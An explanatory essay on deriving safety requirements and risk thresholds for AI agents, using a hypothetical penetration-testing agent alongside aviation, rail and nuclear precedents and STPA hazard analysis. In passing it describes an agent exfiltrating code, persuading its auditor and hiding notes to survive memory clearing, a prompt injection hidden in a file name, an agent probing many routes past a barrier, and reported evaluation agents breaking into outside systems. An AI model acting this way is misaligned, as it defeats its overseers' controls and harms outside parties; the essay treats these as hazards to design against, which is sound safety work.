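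The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Boston fire and concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had caused thermal runaway, which spread to the neighbouring cells. It faulted Boeing for not including design requirements to limit the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the gap during certification. *Boeing 787 Type Certification Special Conditions 25-359-SC* (2014), an appendix to the NTSB's report, reprints the nine conditions.

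Boeing had considered internal short circuits. In a development test, engineers drove a nail into a cell. The cell gave off smoke but the failure didn't spread, and Boeing relied on that result in its safety assessment. However, the test didn't reproduce how the battery was installed in the aircraft. The NTSB recommended testing thermal runaway in the installed battery and bringing in independent experts when the FAA certifies new technology.

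The FAA's conditions already prohibited thermal runaway and mentioned short circuits in single cells. This high-level requirement was right, but Boeing had not turned it into adequate design requirements, and the FAA accepted weak evidence that the battery complied. The security firm could make the same mistake with its scope rule if it tests an agent on a network with no connection to a supplier, because the agent will pass every time.

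Boeing's fix included a steel enclosure for each battery and a vent to the outside, to keep the aircraft safe even if a cell failed. When nobody understands a product well yet, limiting the damage from a failure seems as important as preventing one.

### Nuclear reactors: a rule for any design

Regulators can also write rules that don't assume a particular technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its earlier licensing requirements mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water. In March 2026 it published Part 53, a framework it calls "risk-informed, performance-based, and technology-inclusive" (NRC, 2026). Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, and developers can choose whether to use it (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026). The framework is too recent to have much of a record.

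### What carries over to AI agents

The railway habit of looking for precedent one hazard at a time would work well for the example agent:

| Hazard | Available precedent | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a customer's files to an outside address | Established controls on outgoing traffic, which work whoever issues the command | Code of practice |
| A scan crashes an old machine | Conventional scanning tools that send similar traffic on similar networks | Reference system, with the same speed limits |
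| The agent uses a shared account to enter a supplier's system | None that is close, because conventional tools don't choose their own next step | Explicit risk estimation |

The firm can then focus on the last row. As in De Novo, a regulator could also write special controls when it approves the first agent for hospitals and require later agents to meet them. Independent experts should agree on the tests before the firm runs them, to avoid repeating the 787's history.

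Other parts of these procedures depend on conditions that AI developers often lack, such as a defined use. The FDA cleared UpDoc's software to manage insulin, and the FAA knew which systems on the 787 would use the batteries. A general-purpose model has no defined use, so the procedures suit the example agent better than the model inside it.

They also assume that products change slowly. The FAA issued its battery conditions four and a half years after Boeing applied to have the 787 certified. Under France's two-year rule, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, couldn't serve as a reference until February 2028, by which time its successors may well have replaced it. A regulator could count runs instead of years, since the example agent completes a million runs a year. That would help with common mistakes, but a million runs on similar networks reveal little about an unusual network.

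Accident data are also easier to get in aviation than in AI. The FAA could learn from phone battery fires before any 787 flew, and after two battery failures on the 787, the authorities grounded the whole fleet within days. Most of the companies in the survey of 30 deployed agents had published no safety results, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The security firm can at least require customers to report accidents, and it can stop its own agent everywhere at once.

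The railway methods also deal mainly with faults and mistakes. Foreste and colleagues excluded sabotage and cyber-attacks from their analysis, and STRMTG leaves cybersecurity to a separate analysis. A failure rate is a sensible measure for a faulty brake controller. But an attacker who discovers a hidden instruction that makes the example agent leave its scope will use it repeatedly, so the failure rate in ordinary runs is a poor measure of this danger.

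Explicit estimation, the method left for the most novel hazards, is therefore also the hardest to apply to AI. The European Commission requires that minor changes in a company's assumptions not lead to significantly different requirements. To estimate how often the agent will enter a supplier's system, the firm has to assume how many customers share accounts with suppliers and how often the agent will misuse a shared account. If each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the highest estimate will be 10,000 times the lowest.

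## Can requirements be derived from the harms to be prevented?

The security firm can't reliably estimate how often the example agent will enter a supplier's system, but it knows that this must not happen. It can decide which harms are unacceptable, find the situations that could lead to them, and write down what must hold to keep the agent out of those situations. The firm can do this without a predecessor system and, at first, without probabilities. Engineers call this process hazard analysis, and each result is a derived safety requirement.

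In aviation, mistakes in setting requirements appear to matter more than mistakes in checking the finished product. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, claim that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that it met its safety requirements, and that the fault always lay in requirements that didn't deal with some hazard. The claim is sweeping, but the inadequate design requirements for the Boeing 787's batteries fit the pattern.

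### How the analysis works

One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Many older methods start from components that might fail, but STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington State, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

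The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which records who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Work out how each command could lead to a hazard.
4. Find the possible causes and write requirements against them.

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the example agent, a short list might be harm to a patient, a break-in at an outside organisation, and an attack on a customer through a weakness it paid the firm to find. A full list would also include the theft of customers' files.

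A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten, to describe the whole system instead of one component, and to avoid the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem. A hazard also can't be a state that the system needs to be in to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does "the agent can break into machines". Three hazards that do qualify are:

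- **H1:** The agent acts on a machine outside its authorised scope.
- **H2:** The agent puts more load on a machine than the machine can bear.
- **H3:** The customer relies on a report that omits a serious weakness.

The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a requirement. H1 becomes "The agent shall not act on any machine outside its authorised scope", a requirement the firm already had. A second form is more useful here because it applies once the agent has violated the first: "If the agent acts on a machine outside its authorised scope, the firm shall detect this and stop the run within one minute."

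### Who controls what

In the control structure, the AI developer supplies versions of the model, and the firm approves them and can stop any run. The customer's security team provides the scope list and starts each run. The agent gives commands to its tools, which act on the network. Information flows back as tool output to the agent, logs to the firm and a report to the customer.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions that any controller, human or machine, must meet: it needs a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the system, and an accurate picture of how the system behaves. The customer's security team knows the network best and wants the agent to stay in scope. But the team receives its report only at the end of a run that lasts hours, so even with a stop button it wouldn't know when to press it. The original product description already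 contained this gap, which yields a requirement to show the team, during the run, which machine the agent is working on.

AI companies have a similar gap. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their internal agents' sessions after the sessions end. A reviewer may therefore raise the alarm after the agent's code is in use.

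### From commands to requirements

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some circumstances. Analysts check four possibilities for each command: it is missing when needed, it does harm when given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. If the example agent's control structure contains 12 kinds of command, the analysts have to consider 48 possibilities, though many will turn out to be harmless.

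They then ask why a sensible controller would act that way. Often its picture of the situation is wrong. The agent might use a shared account because nothing it has seen suggests that the account also opens a supplier's system. Six lines from the analysis might look like this:

| Hazard and loss | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, break-in at an outside organisation | The agent logs in to a supplier's system | The scope list names an account but not the systems it opens | The customer shall list the systems that each account may open, and software outside the agent shall block all others |
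| H1, break-in at an outside organisation | The firm's duty engineer doesn't stop a run that has left its scope | The engineer needs a manager's approval | The duty engineer shall be able to stop any run without approval |
| H1, break-in at an outside organisation | The firm approves a version that leaves its scope | The test network had no supplier connections | The test network shall include shared accounts and simulated suppliers, and shall have no route to real systems |
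| H2, harm to a patient | The customer starts a run while a listed device is treating someone | The scope list is a month old | The customer shall confirm the list on the day of each run |
| H2, harm to a patient | The agent keeps scanning a machine that has slowed down | The agent mistakes the delay for a defence | The scanning tool shall stop when a machine's response time doubles |
| H3, attack through a missed weakness | The agent ends its search too soon | The run reaches its token limit | The report shall list every machine that the agent did not examine |

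The customer, the firm's staff and the test network each have requirements to meet, and training the model better would not by itself satisfy any of the six. Dobbe argues that this is normal, because safety depends on how a model, its users and the surrounding institutions interact. A developer who analysed only the model would have no reason to ask whether the duty engineer needs a manager's permission.

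The firm will derive the rule about isolating the test network only if it counts testing as part of the system. Including testing seems wise, because agents in AISI's tests took action against real people, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

New requirements can also create new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which protects an aircraft's electronics but can also fail. With the scanning tool, an attacker already in the network could slow a machine down so that the tool left it alone. The last requirement in the table partly covers this, since the customer would see that nobody had examined the machine. Analysts repeat the process until the list stops changing.

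### What analysts have found in AI systems

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tested the method on a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the sketch, an AI company uses automated monitors and a human auditor to prevent its internal research agent from sending confidential code outside the company.

Mylius listed six losses and began from a threat model with 18 hazards. For the demonstration, he followed one loss and one hazard through four unsafe control actions. He found several causes that the sketch had not made explicit:

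- The security team detects an attempt to send code out, but it lacks the authority to shut the agent down when research managers object.
- The software tells the agent to clear its memory, and nothing checks that this has worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.
- The agent stores notes in ordinary files, so that it keeps information after its memory has been cleared.

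These findings are useful, and the first would be hard to discover by testing a model. But the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same amount of time, and let only one use STPA. Without that comparison, the study is better evidence for careful analysis in general than for STPA in particular.

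The same caution applies to the handbook's claims. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same causes and more, at lower cost. They are the method's main advocates, and proponents presented some of those comparisons at workshops devoted to it. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. Thomas was one of the two people who reported it.

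Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One hazard in their analysis is that a model's safeguards no longer match its abilities. They derived two requirements from it: the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities, and if they fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. They also noticed that the published policies named someone who could widen a model's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. A company may well have such a person but not mention them in its published policies. For the example agent, the firm can require that anyone who can extend the agent's permissions can also withdraw them.

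The team declined to rank its findings because ranking them would require data on how often things go wrong, which AI companies don't publish. STPA has the same limitation for the security firm. The firm can use it to derive a requirement to block connections to suppliers, but not to determine how often the block may fail.

### The step from the system to the model

Requirements for the whole system are only useful if engineers can turn them into requirements for its parts, which is difficult when one part is a trained model. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the research on this step and found little work that systematically derives a model's requirements from those of the system around it. Most of their examples come from self-driving cars.

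Suppose a car must not hit pedestrians. Its engineers might require the image-recognition model to reach 99 per cent recall, where

recall = pedestrians detected / (pedestrians detected + pedestrians missed)

The missed 1 per cent could be people far from the road or people crossing it in the dark, and recall would be the same in both cases. Shahbeigi and Hawkins therefore warn that high recall doesn't directly translate into safe operation.

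They suggest adding a "satisfaction argument" to each link, a written reason why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. One method in the survey combined STPA with five other modelling techniques and used a table to show which elements were related, but its developers didn't explain the relationships. For the example agent, the argument might be that blocking connections at the network keeps the agent in scope because all its tools connect through that point. An engineer who later adds a tool with its own internet connection can then see which requirement has lost its support. Replacing or retraining the model should prompt the same check.

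### Can analysts list hazards that they haven't imagined?

The most serious objection to hazard analysis is that people can only write down the hazards they think of. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can uncover "unknown unknowns" early in development. But despite aviation's long experience with hazard analysis, Boeing failed to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor on the 737 MAX, an example Bloomfield and Rushby call egregious. Builders of AI agents have far less experience to draw on.

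Starting from losses is a partial answer. An agent can misbehave in countless ways, but people would find only a few kinds of outcome unacceptable, so a list of losses is much easier to complete than a list of faults. A requirement written against a hazard can also cover causes that nobody has thought of. For example, software that blocks every connection outside the authorised scope works whether the agent has misread the scope, obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction or done something new, as long as the agent can't get round the software.

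Deriving requirements from harms doesn't protect against hazards that nobody has imagined. Suppose customers start giving the example agent's reports to a second AI agent that repairs weaknesses. An attacker hides an instruction in a file name, the example agent copies the name accurately into its report, and the repair agent obeys the instruction. The example agent has stayed in scope, overloaded nothing and omitted nothing. As with the cars on the ferry, the harm comes from a combination that neither designer considered.

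Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same documents, so the firm could use two teams and compare their lists. If one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, which suggests that they both missed about four. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to miss the same scenarios, it will be too low.

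AI-specific prompts can reduce shared blind spots. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) provides prompts that link general causes of lost control to characteristics of AI. Language models can also suggest scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used one for this but warn that it can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and identifies hazards such as releasing a report with unresolved errors. A firm that uses such a tool therefore needs requirements for it too.

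The other replies rely on observation. In open-ended testing, the firm would give testers the list of losses but not the list of hazards, and ask them to cause a loss in any way they can. They might well try feeding a report to another agent. Yu and colleagues found that such testing is rare among safety benchmarks.

Near-misses are another source. Mylius defines a near-miss as an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have under other conditions. If the agent tried to enter a supplier's system ten times a year, and one attempt in 50 caused serious harm, the firm could expect only one serious accident every five years, so it would probably have plenty of warning. To benefit from these warnings, the firm has to record surprising events as well as those on its list, because software that only counts breaches of scope would never flag the strange file name.

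Observation also helps with a problem that STPA alone tends to miss. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards can weaken through a series of reasonable decisions, even though no single command is unsafe. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to detect anything, and review more work in the same time. The firm could track this by recording how many exceptions are in force and how long each has lasted.

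Open-ended testing and near-miss reports work for hazards that give some warning and can be survived the first time they occur. They fail when the first occurrence is a disaster, so the firm has to limit the damage from such hazards in advance, for example by running a new version for only a few customers.

### Requirements that seem to have no test

Some hazards lead to requirements that nobody knows how to check. H3 leads to the requirement "The report shall not mislead the customer", but two readers could disagree about whether a report is misleading, and even one reader can be inconsistent. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider it impractical to specify such concepts fully, and recommend specifying what one can and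 monitoring the system in use.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives requirements from potential harms for an agent that resolves calendar clashes by moving meetings and emailing the people affected. The agent might tell colleagues that a meeting has moved because of the user's medical appointment. An adapted version of STPA produces the requirement that emails shall not include private information without the user's permission. Software can't check this requirement as it stands, so the team replaces it with a stricter rule that no email may include details of an event its recipient isn't attending.

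The team built a formal model of this design and used software to search its possible sequences of actions, up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. The result has not been shown for a working agent, and it depends on correct privacy labels. The rule will also block some harmless emails unless the user approves them.

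The security firm could treat "shall not mislead" in the same way. It could require a log entry for every weakness in the report, a list of the machines that the agent didn't examine, and a ranking by severity on the first page. A report could meet all three requirements and still mislead readers, so the firm should also test its effect on them. It could plant known weaknesses in a test network, give the agent's report to 100 security staff, and require at least 95 to identify the three most serious weaknesses. This test covers the kind of misunderstanding that leads to the loss, though not everything that "mislead" means. The objection can therefore be largely answered for a narrow product.

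### When a model has no fixed use

Like the approval procedures of other industries, hazard analysis suits the example agent better than the general-purpose model inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must carry out the early steps, including hazard analysis, because the model's developer doesn't know where the model will be used. Existing standards for managing AI risk don't solve this problem, since most predate general-purpose models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

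The usual reply is to limit what the system is used for, as Doshi and colleagues do by focusing on agents with one task. This works well for the example agent if the firm enforces that limit. If a customer starts using the agent to monitor its employees, the analysis no longer applies.

Bounding the use works only partly for the model itself. An AI developer can analyse its own internal use, as Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues did from the outside. It can also give a firm using the model facts to work from, such as how often the model obeys instructions hidden in files, and notify the firm before changing the model. But once people can download a model, the developer can't enforce limits on how they use it. The developer can still start from a few catastrophic losses, such as a large-scale cyber-attack, but the control structure would have to include users it doesn't know about, some of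 whom want the loss to happen.

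## Can a requirement be a numerical limit on risk?

Hazard analysis led the security firm to require a block on the example agent's connections to suppliers, but it didn't set a limit on how often the block may fail. A risk threshold can provide that kind of limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

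A requirement can set a numerical limit on risk without a predecessor, because the limit refers to the harm rather than to an earlier product. Such limits are still rare in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that safety-critical industries judge risk by severity and likelihood, while AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk. The European Commission's Code of Practice requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it accepts a word such as "moderate" as the estimate and sets no numerical limit.

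### Choosing the number

One way to choose a limit is to start from the risks that people already live with. "Minimum endogenous mortality", a principle from German railways that the European standard EN 50126 describes, starts from the risk of dying because of technology, such as transport or machinery, as opposed to illness. In developed countries the standard puts this risk at its lowest for children aged 5 to 15, at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new system must not raise it noticeably. The standard assumes that up to 20 technical systems may endanger the same person, so each system gets a twentieth:

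0.0002 / 20 = 0.00001, or one death per 100,000 people a year

This limit would protect individual patients from the example agent, but it does little to limit total deaths. If the firm's hospital customers treat 10 million people a year and each counts as exposed for the whole year, the limit allows 100 deaths. Regulators therefore often add a second limit for accidents that kill many people at once, but they disagree widely on where to set it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A limit on deaths also doesn't cover a break-in at a supplier that harms nobody physically.

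The British principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) also takes cost into account. It usually has two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

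Suppose a serious break-in at a supplier would cost 50 million dollars and the firm expects one every ten years, an average loss of 5 million a year. A monitor that halves the frequency is worth 2.5 million a year. If it costs 500,000 a year, the firm must install it. If it costs 4 million a year, the firm would lose money but might still have to install it, because a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If it costs 50 million a year, the firm could refuse. Critics call the principle vague, and it is unclear where between 4 and 50 million the firm could start to refuse. But the principle suits a new product in one respect, because the firm has to reconsider whenever a cheaper safeguard appears.

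Neither method produces a single correct number. Suppose the firm and its customers agree on a limit for the example agent of one serious out-of-scope act in ten years, where "serious" means harming a patient or breaking into an outside organisation.

### How many clean runs would show that the agent meets it?

A limit of one serious act in ten years equals one in 10 million runs if the system runs 1 million times a year. The requirement should include the assumed number of runs per year, because heavier use would need a stricter limit per run.

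To test it, suppose that every run has the same probability p of a serious act and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, the firm needs so many clean runs that an agent with rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a serious act:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
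2. Taking natural logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n must be at least 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p at one in 10 million, the firm needs 30 million runs without a serious act, or 30 years of service. One serious act during those runs would raise the number needed to about 47 million. Even an agent whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test of 30 million runs.

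The runs must also be representative of the agent's work. The firm learns much less from 1,000 repeats on one test network than from runs on 1,000 different networks.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing could not establish the failure rates that aviation demands of software. Aviation's limit, like the strictest railway target, takes 3 billion hours without failure to confirm, or more than 340,000 years on one computer. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained that if a system has run for some time without failing and engineers know little else about it, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of running for the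 same time again without failing. A million runs of the example agent without failure would therefore justify roughly even odds that the next million will also be free of failures.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, so large fleets can reach the mileage, at least for events as common as road deaths. But the software changed along the way, and somebody has to judge whether the early miles are still evidence about the current version. The security firm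 would face the same question every time it replaced the agent's model.

### Adding a barrier

The block on outside connections gives the firm a second line of defence, which can reduce the testing. Suppose this barrier fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If the agent and the barrier fail independently, the rate of serious acts is the product of their failure rates, so the agent's own limit relaxes:

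1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

| What the firm tests | Limit | Clean runs or attempts for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent with no barrier | 1 in 10 million runs | 30 million runs, or 30 years of service |
| The agent behind the barrier | 1 in 10,000 runs | 30,000 runs, or 11 days of service |
| The barrier | 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts |

If two claims are each tested at 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that both are true may be only about 90 per cent. Testing each at 97.5 per cent raises that to at least 95 per cent and takes roughly 37,000 runs and 3,700 attempts, still far fewer than 30 million.

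This enormous saving depends entirely on independence. The calculation must use the barrier's failure rate in the runs where the agent tries to leave its scope, which could be much higher than its average rate. Suppose the agent, whose job is to find gaps in defences, tries 100 different routes after being blocked, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Serious acts would then happen nine or ten times a year instead of once in ten years.

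*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) draws a basic distinction between AI and most hardware. Engineers can mathematically combine the failure rates of a power network's generators and circuit breakers. But an AI system can discover and exploit ways to fail that nobody had listed, so its failure rate may change while it operates.

A shared cause can also defeat both defences without any probing. If a is the agent's failure rate, b the barrier's, and c the chance of one fault that disables both, then

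rate of serious acts ≈ a × b + c

Suppose the customer's scope list wrongly includes a supplier's server in one run in a million. The agent and the barrier both rely on the list, so both allow the connection. If each such mistake led to a serious act, serious acts would occur at ten times the limit, however reliable the agent and the barrier were otherwise.

Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to a then-popular remedy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. They argued that no feasible experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already produced evidence against independence. Programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and in a million tests the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

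The firm can recover some of the benefit by adding requirements. If the barrier stops the run at the first blocked attempt, the agent gets one try instead of 100. If the barrier takes its list of machines from the customer's own inventory, a mistake in the scope list no longer defeats both safeguards. The agent must also have no way to change the barrier's settings. These measures make independence more plausible, but the firm still can't verify it to one part in 10 million.

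### Other partial ways round the limit

Testers can concentrate on the runs where a serious act is possible. If only one run in 1,000 involves an account shared with a supplier, and serious acts can happen only in those runs, the limit becomes one serious act in 10,000 such runs. About 30,000 clean runs with shared accounts would be enough. This approach works only if the firm has correctly identified the dangerous situations.

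A related method splits a rare event into stages. To break into a supplier's system, the agent might have to find a shared account, log in with it and then attack a machine. Testers save a run once the agent has found the account, then restart it from there many times to measure how often the agent logs in. Rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for the three stages multiply to 1 in 10 million, and the firm can measure each rate with thousands of runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for multi-step agent tasks, warns that such certificates depend on modelling assumptions that audits don't test. For instance, an agent that found a route to the supplier without the shared account would bypass the first two stages.

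The number of clean runs required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can lie from the true one. But the paper warns that this bound is very conservative and may prevent developers from certifying models that are safe enough. For the agent's relaxed limit of 1 in 10,000, the standard one-sided form of the inequality would require about 150 million clean runs, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three. The rule of three needs fewer runs because it uses the fact that each run either contains a serious act or doesn't.

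None of these methods deals well with an attacker who searches for inputs that make the agent misbehave. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that one strict test procedure gave no false assurance, but only because it certified nothing. The target was to certify at least 80 per cent of the safe cases. A regulator should therefore ask how many acceptable systems a test would approve as well as how many dangerous ones it would catch.

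### Estimating harm that nobody can count

The security firm can at least count runs. The AI developer has a harder problem, because much of the harm from its model would come from criminals whose number, skill and plans it doesn't know. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The developer or a regulator would:

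1. set a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm
2. build a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's abilities to that harm
3. find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back below

The developer then tests for the ability, which is easier to measure than the risk. Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company that exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or run further tests.

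Risk models of this kind come from the nuclear industry. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by breaking it into smaller events, assigning a probability to each and combining the probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this method, probabilistic risk assessment, to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace each route from an ability to a harm, working from both ends, then place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions. The bands avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports. When assessors disagree, they examine each other's reasoning and choose the highest estimate that still seems reasonable. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the final figure shouldn't be read as a best guess.

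Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and produced numbers for nine kinds of cyber-attack, from phishing to espionage. For each, they calculated

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of causing 200,000 dollars of damage, the expected harm is 10 million dollars a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected harm would rise about fivefold, to 51 million dollars, although no single change looks dramatic.

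The team first estimated what each factor would be without AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change if a model could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then revised them after a group discussion. Each expert had to make up to 50 sets of estimates for this one kind of attack, so for the others the team had a language model play five different experts and one human expert check the results. The team then used a computer to draw thousands of random values from the estimates and calculate a range for the total.

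In seven of the nine cases, the model of the attack showed more harm with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The comparison between people's estimates and the language model's is a better guide to how far to trust the figures. For probabilities, the two differed by 6 per cent on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. If they were 70 per cent lower for all three quantities, its total would be 37 times lower. The estimates of the total increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a value with AI that was three times lower than the starting value without it, apparently by overlooking the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

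Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to ask how widely a developer could release a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. They chose the other inputs as illustrations. They calculate that to keep damage below their benchmark of 1 billion dollars, the figure in California's AI safety law, safeguards would have to cut the model's effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with open public access.

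That percentage implies about 67 billion dollars of extra harm a year under public access. The result scales with the starting figure for cybercrime, and the plausible range for that figure alone puts the extra harm anywhere from about 13 billion to 133 billion dollars. The measured inputs are also uncertain. A model that completes a simulated attack in two of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. The comparison with the law is loose, because the law's billion dollars refers to one incident and the estimate covers a year. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to propose any number.

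### Is a doubtful number better than none?

A figure such as "1.5 per cent" can look like a measurement when most of its inputs are guesses. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this, because a developer that wants to release a model can choose assumptions that bring the estimate below the limit. They suggest using outside assessors and having different people assess different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. There is also no agreed method that companies could be held to. The EU Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what that is.

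Extreme harms cause a different difficulty when risk is calculated as probability times severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so a numerical limit would forbid every model with even a negligible chance of causing such a catastrophe and couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a much safer one. A limit on probability alone avoids this problem, but somebody would still have to estimate that probability with no past cases to learn from.

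The reply is that developers accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. A written estimate lets other people find the assumption they disagree with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. For the example agent, such a diagram could give the barrier one failure rate for a single attempt and a higher one for repeated attempts. A critic could then challenge either figure, and the firm could update it after new tests.

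This reply is a convincing reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to decide whether a system passes. A sensible test is whether the decision stays the same across the whole plausible range. Anterola and colleagues' finding about public access passes this test, because even with the lowest figure for cybercrime, the extra harm is 13 times the benchmark. Their conclusion about access for vetted customers changes with the assumptions, so it can't justify a release.

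The security firm can apply the same test. Suppose its estimates range from one serious act a year to one in 1,000 years, mainly because nobody knows how many customers share accounts with suppliers. A limit of one act in ten years falls inside that range, so the firm can't use the estimates to approve or reject the agent. But the firm can see what it needs to find out next, and asking customers about their accounts takes much less work than 30 million runs.

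## How are thresholds written for capabilities that no model has yet shown?

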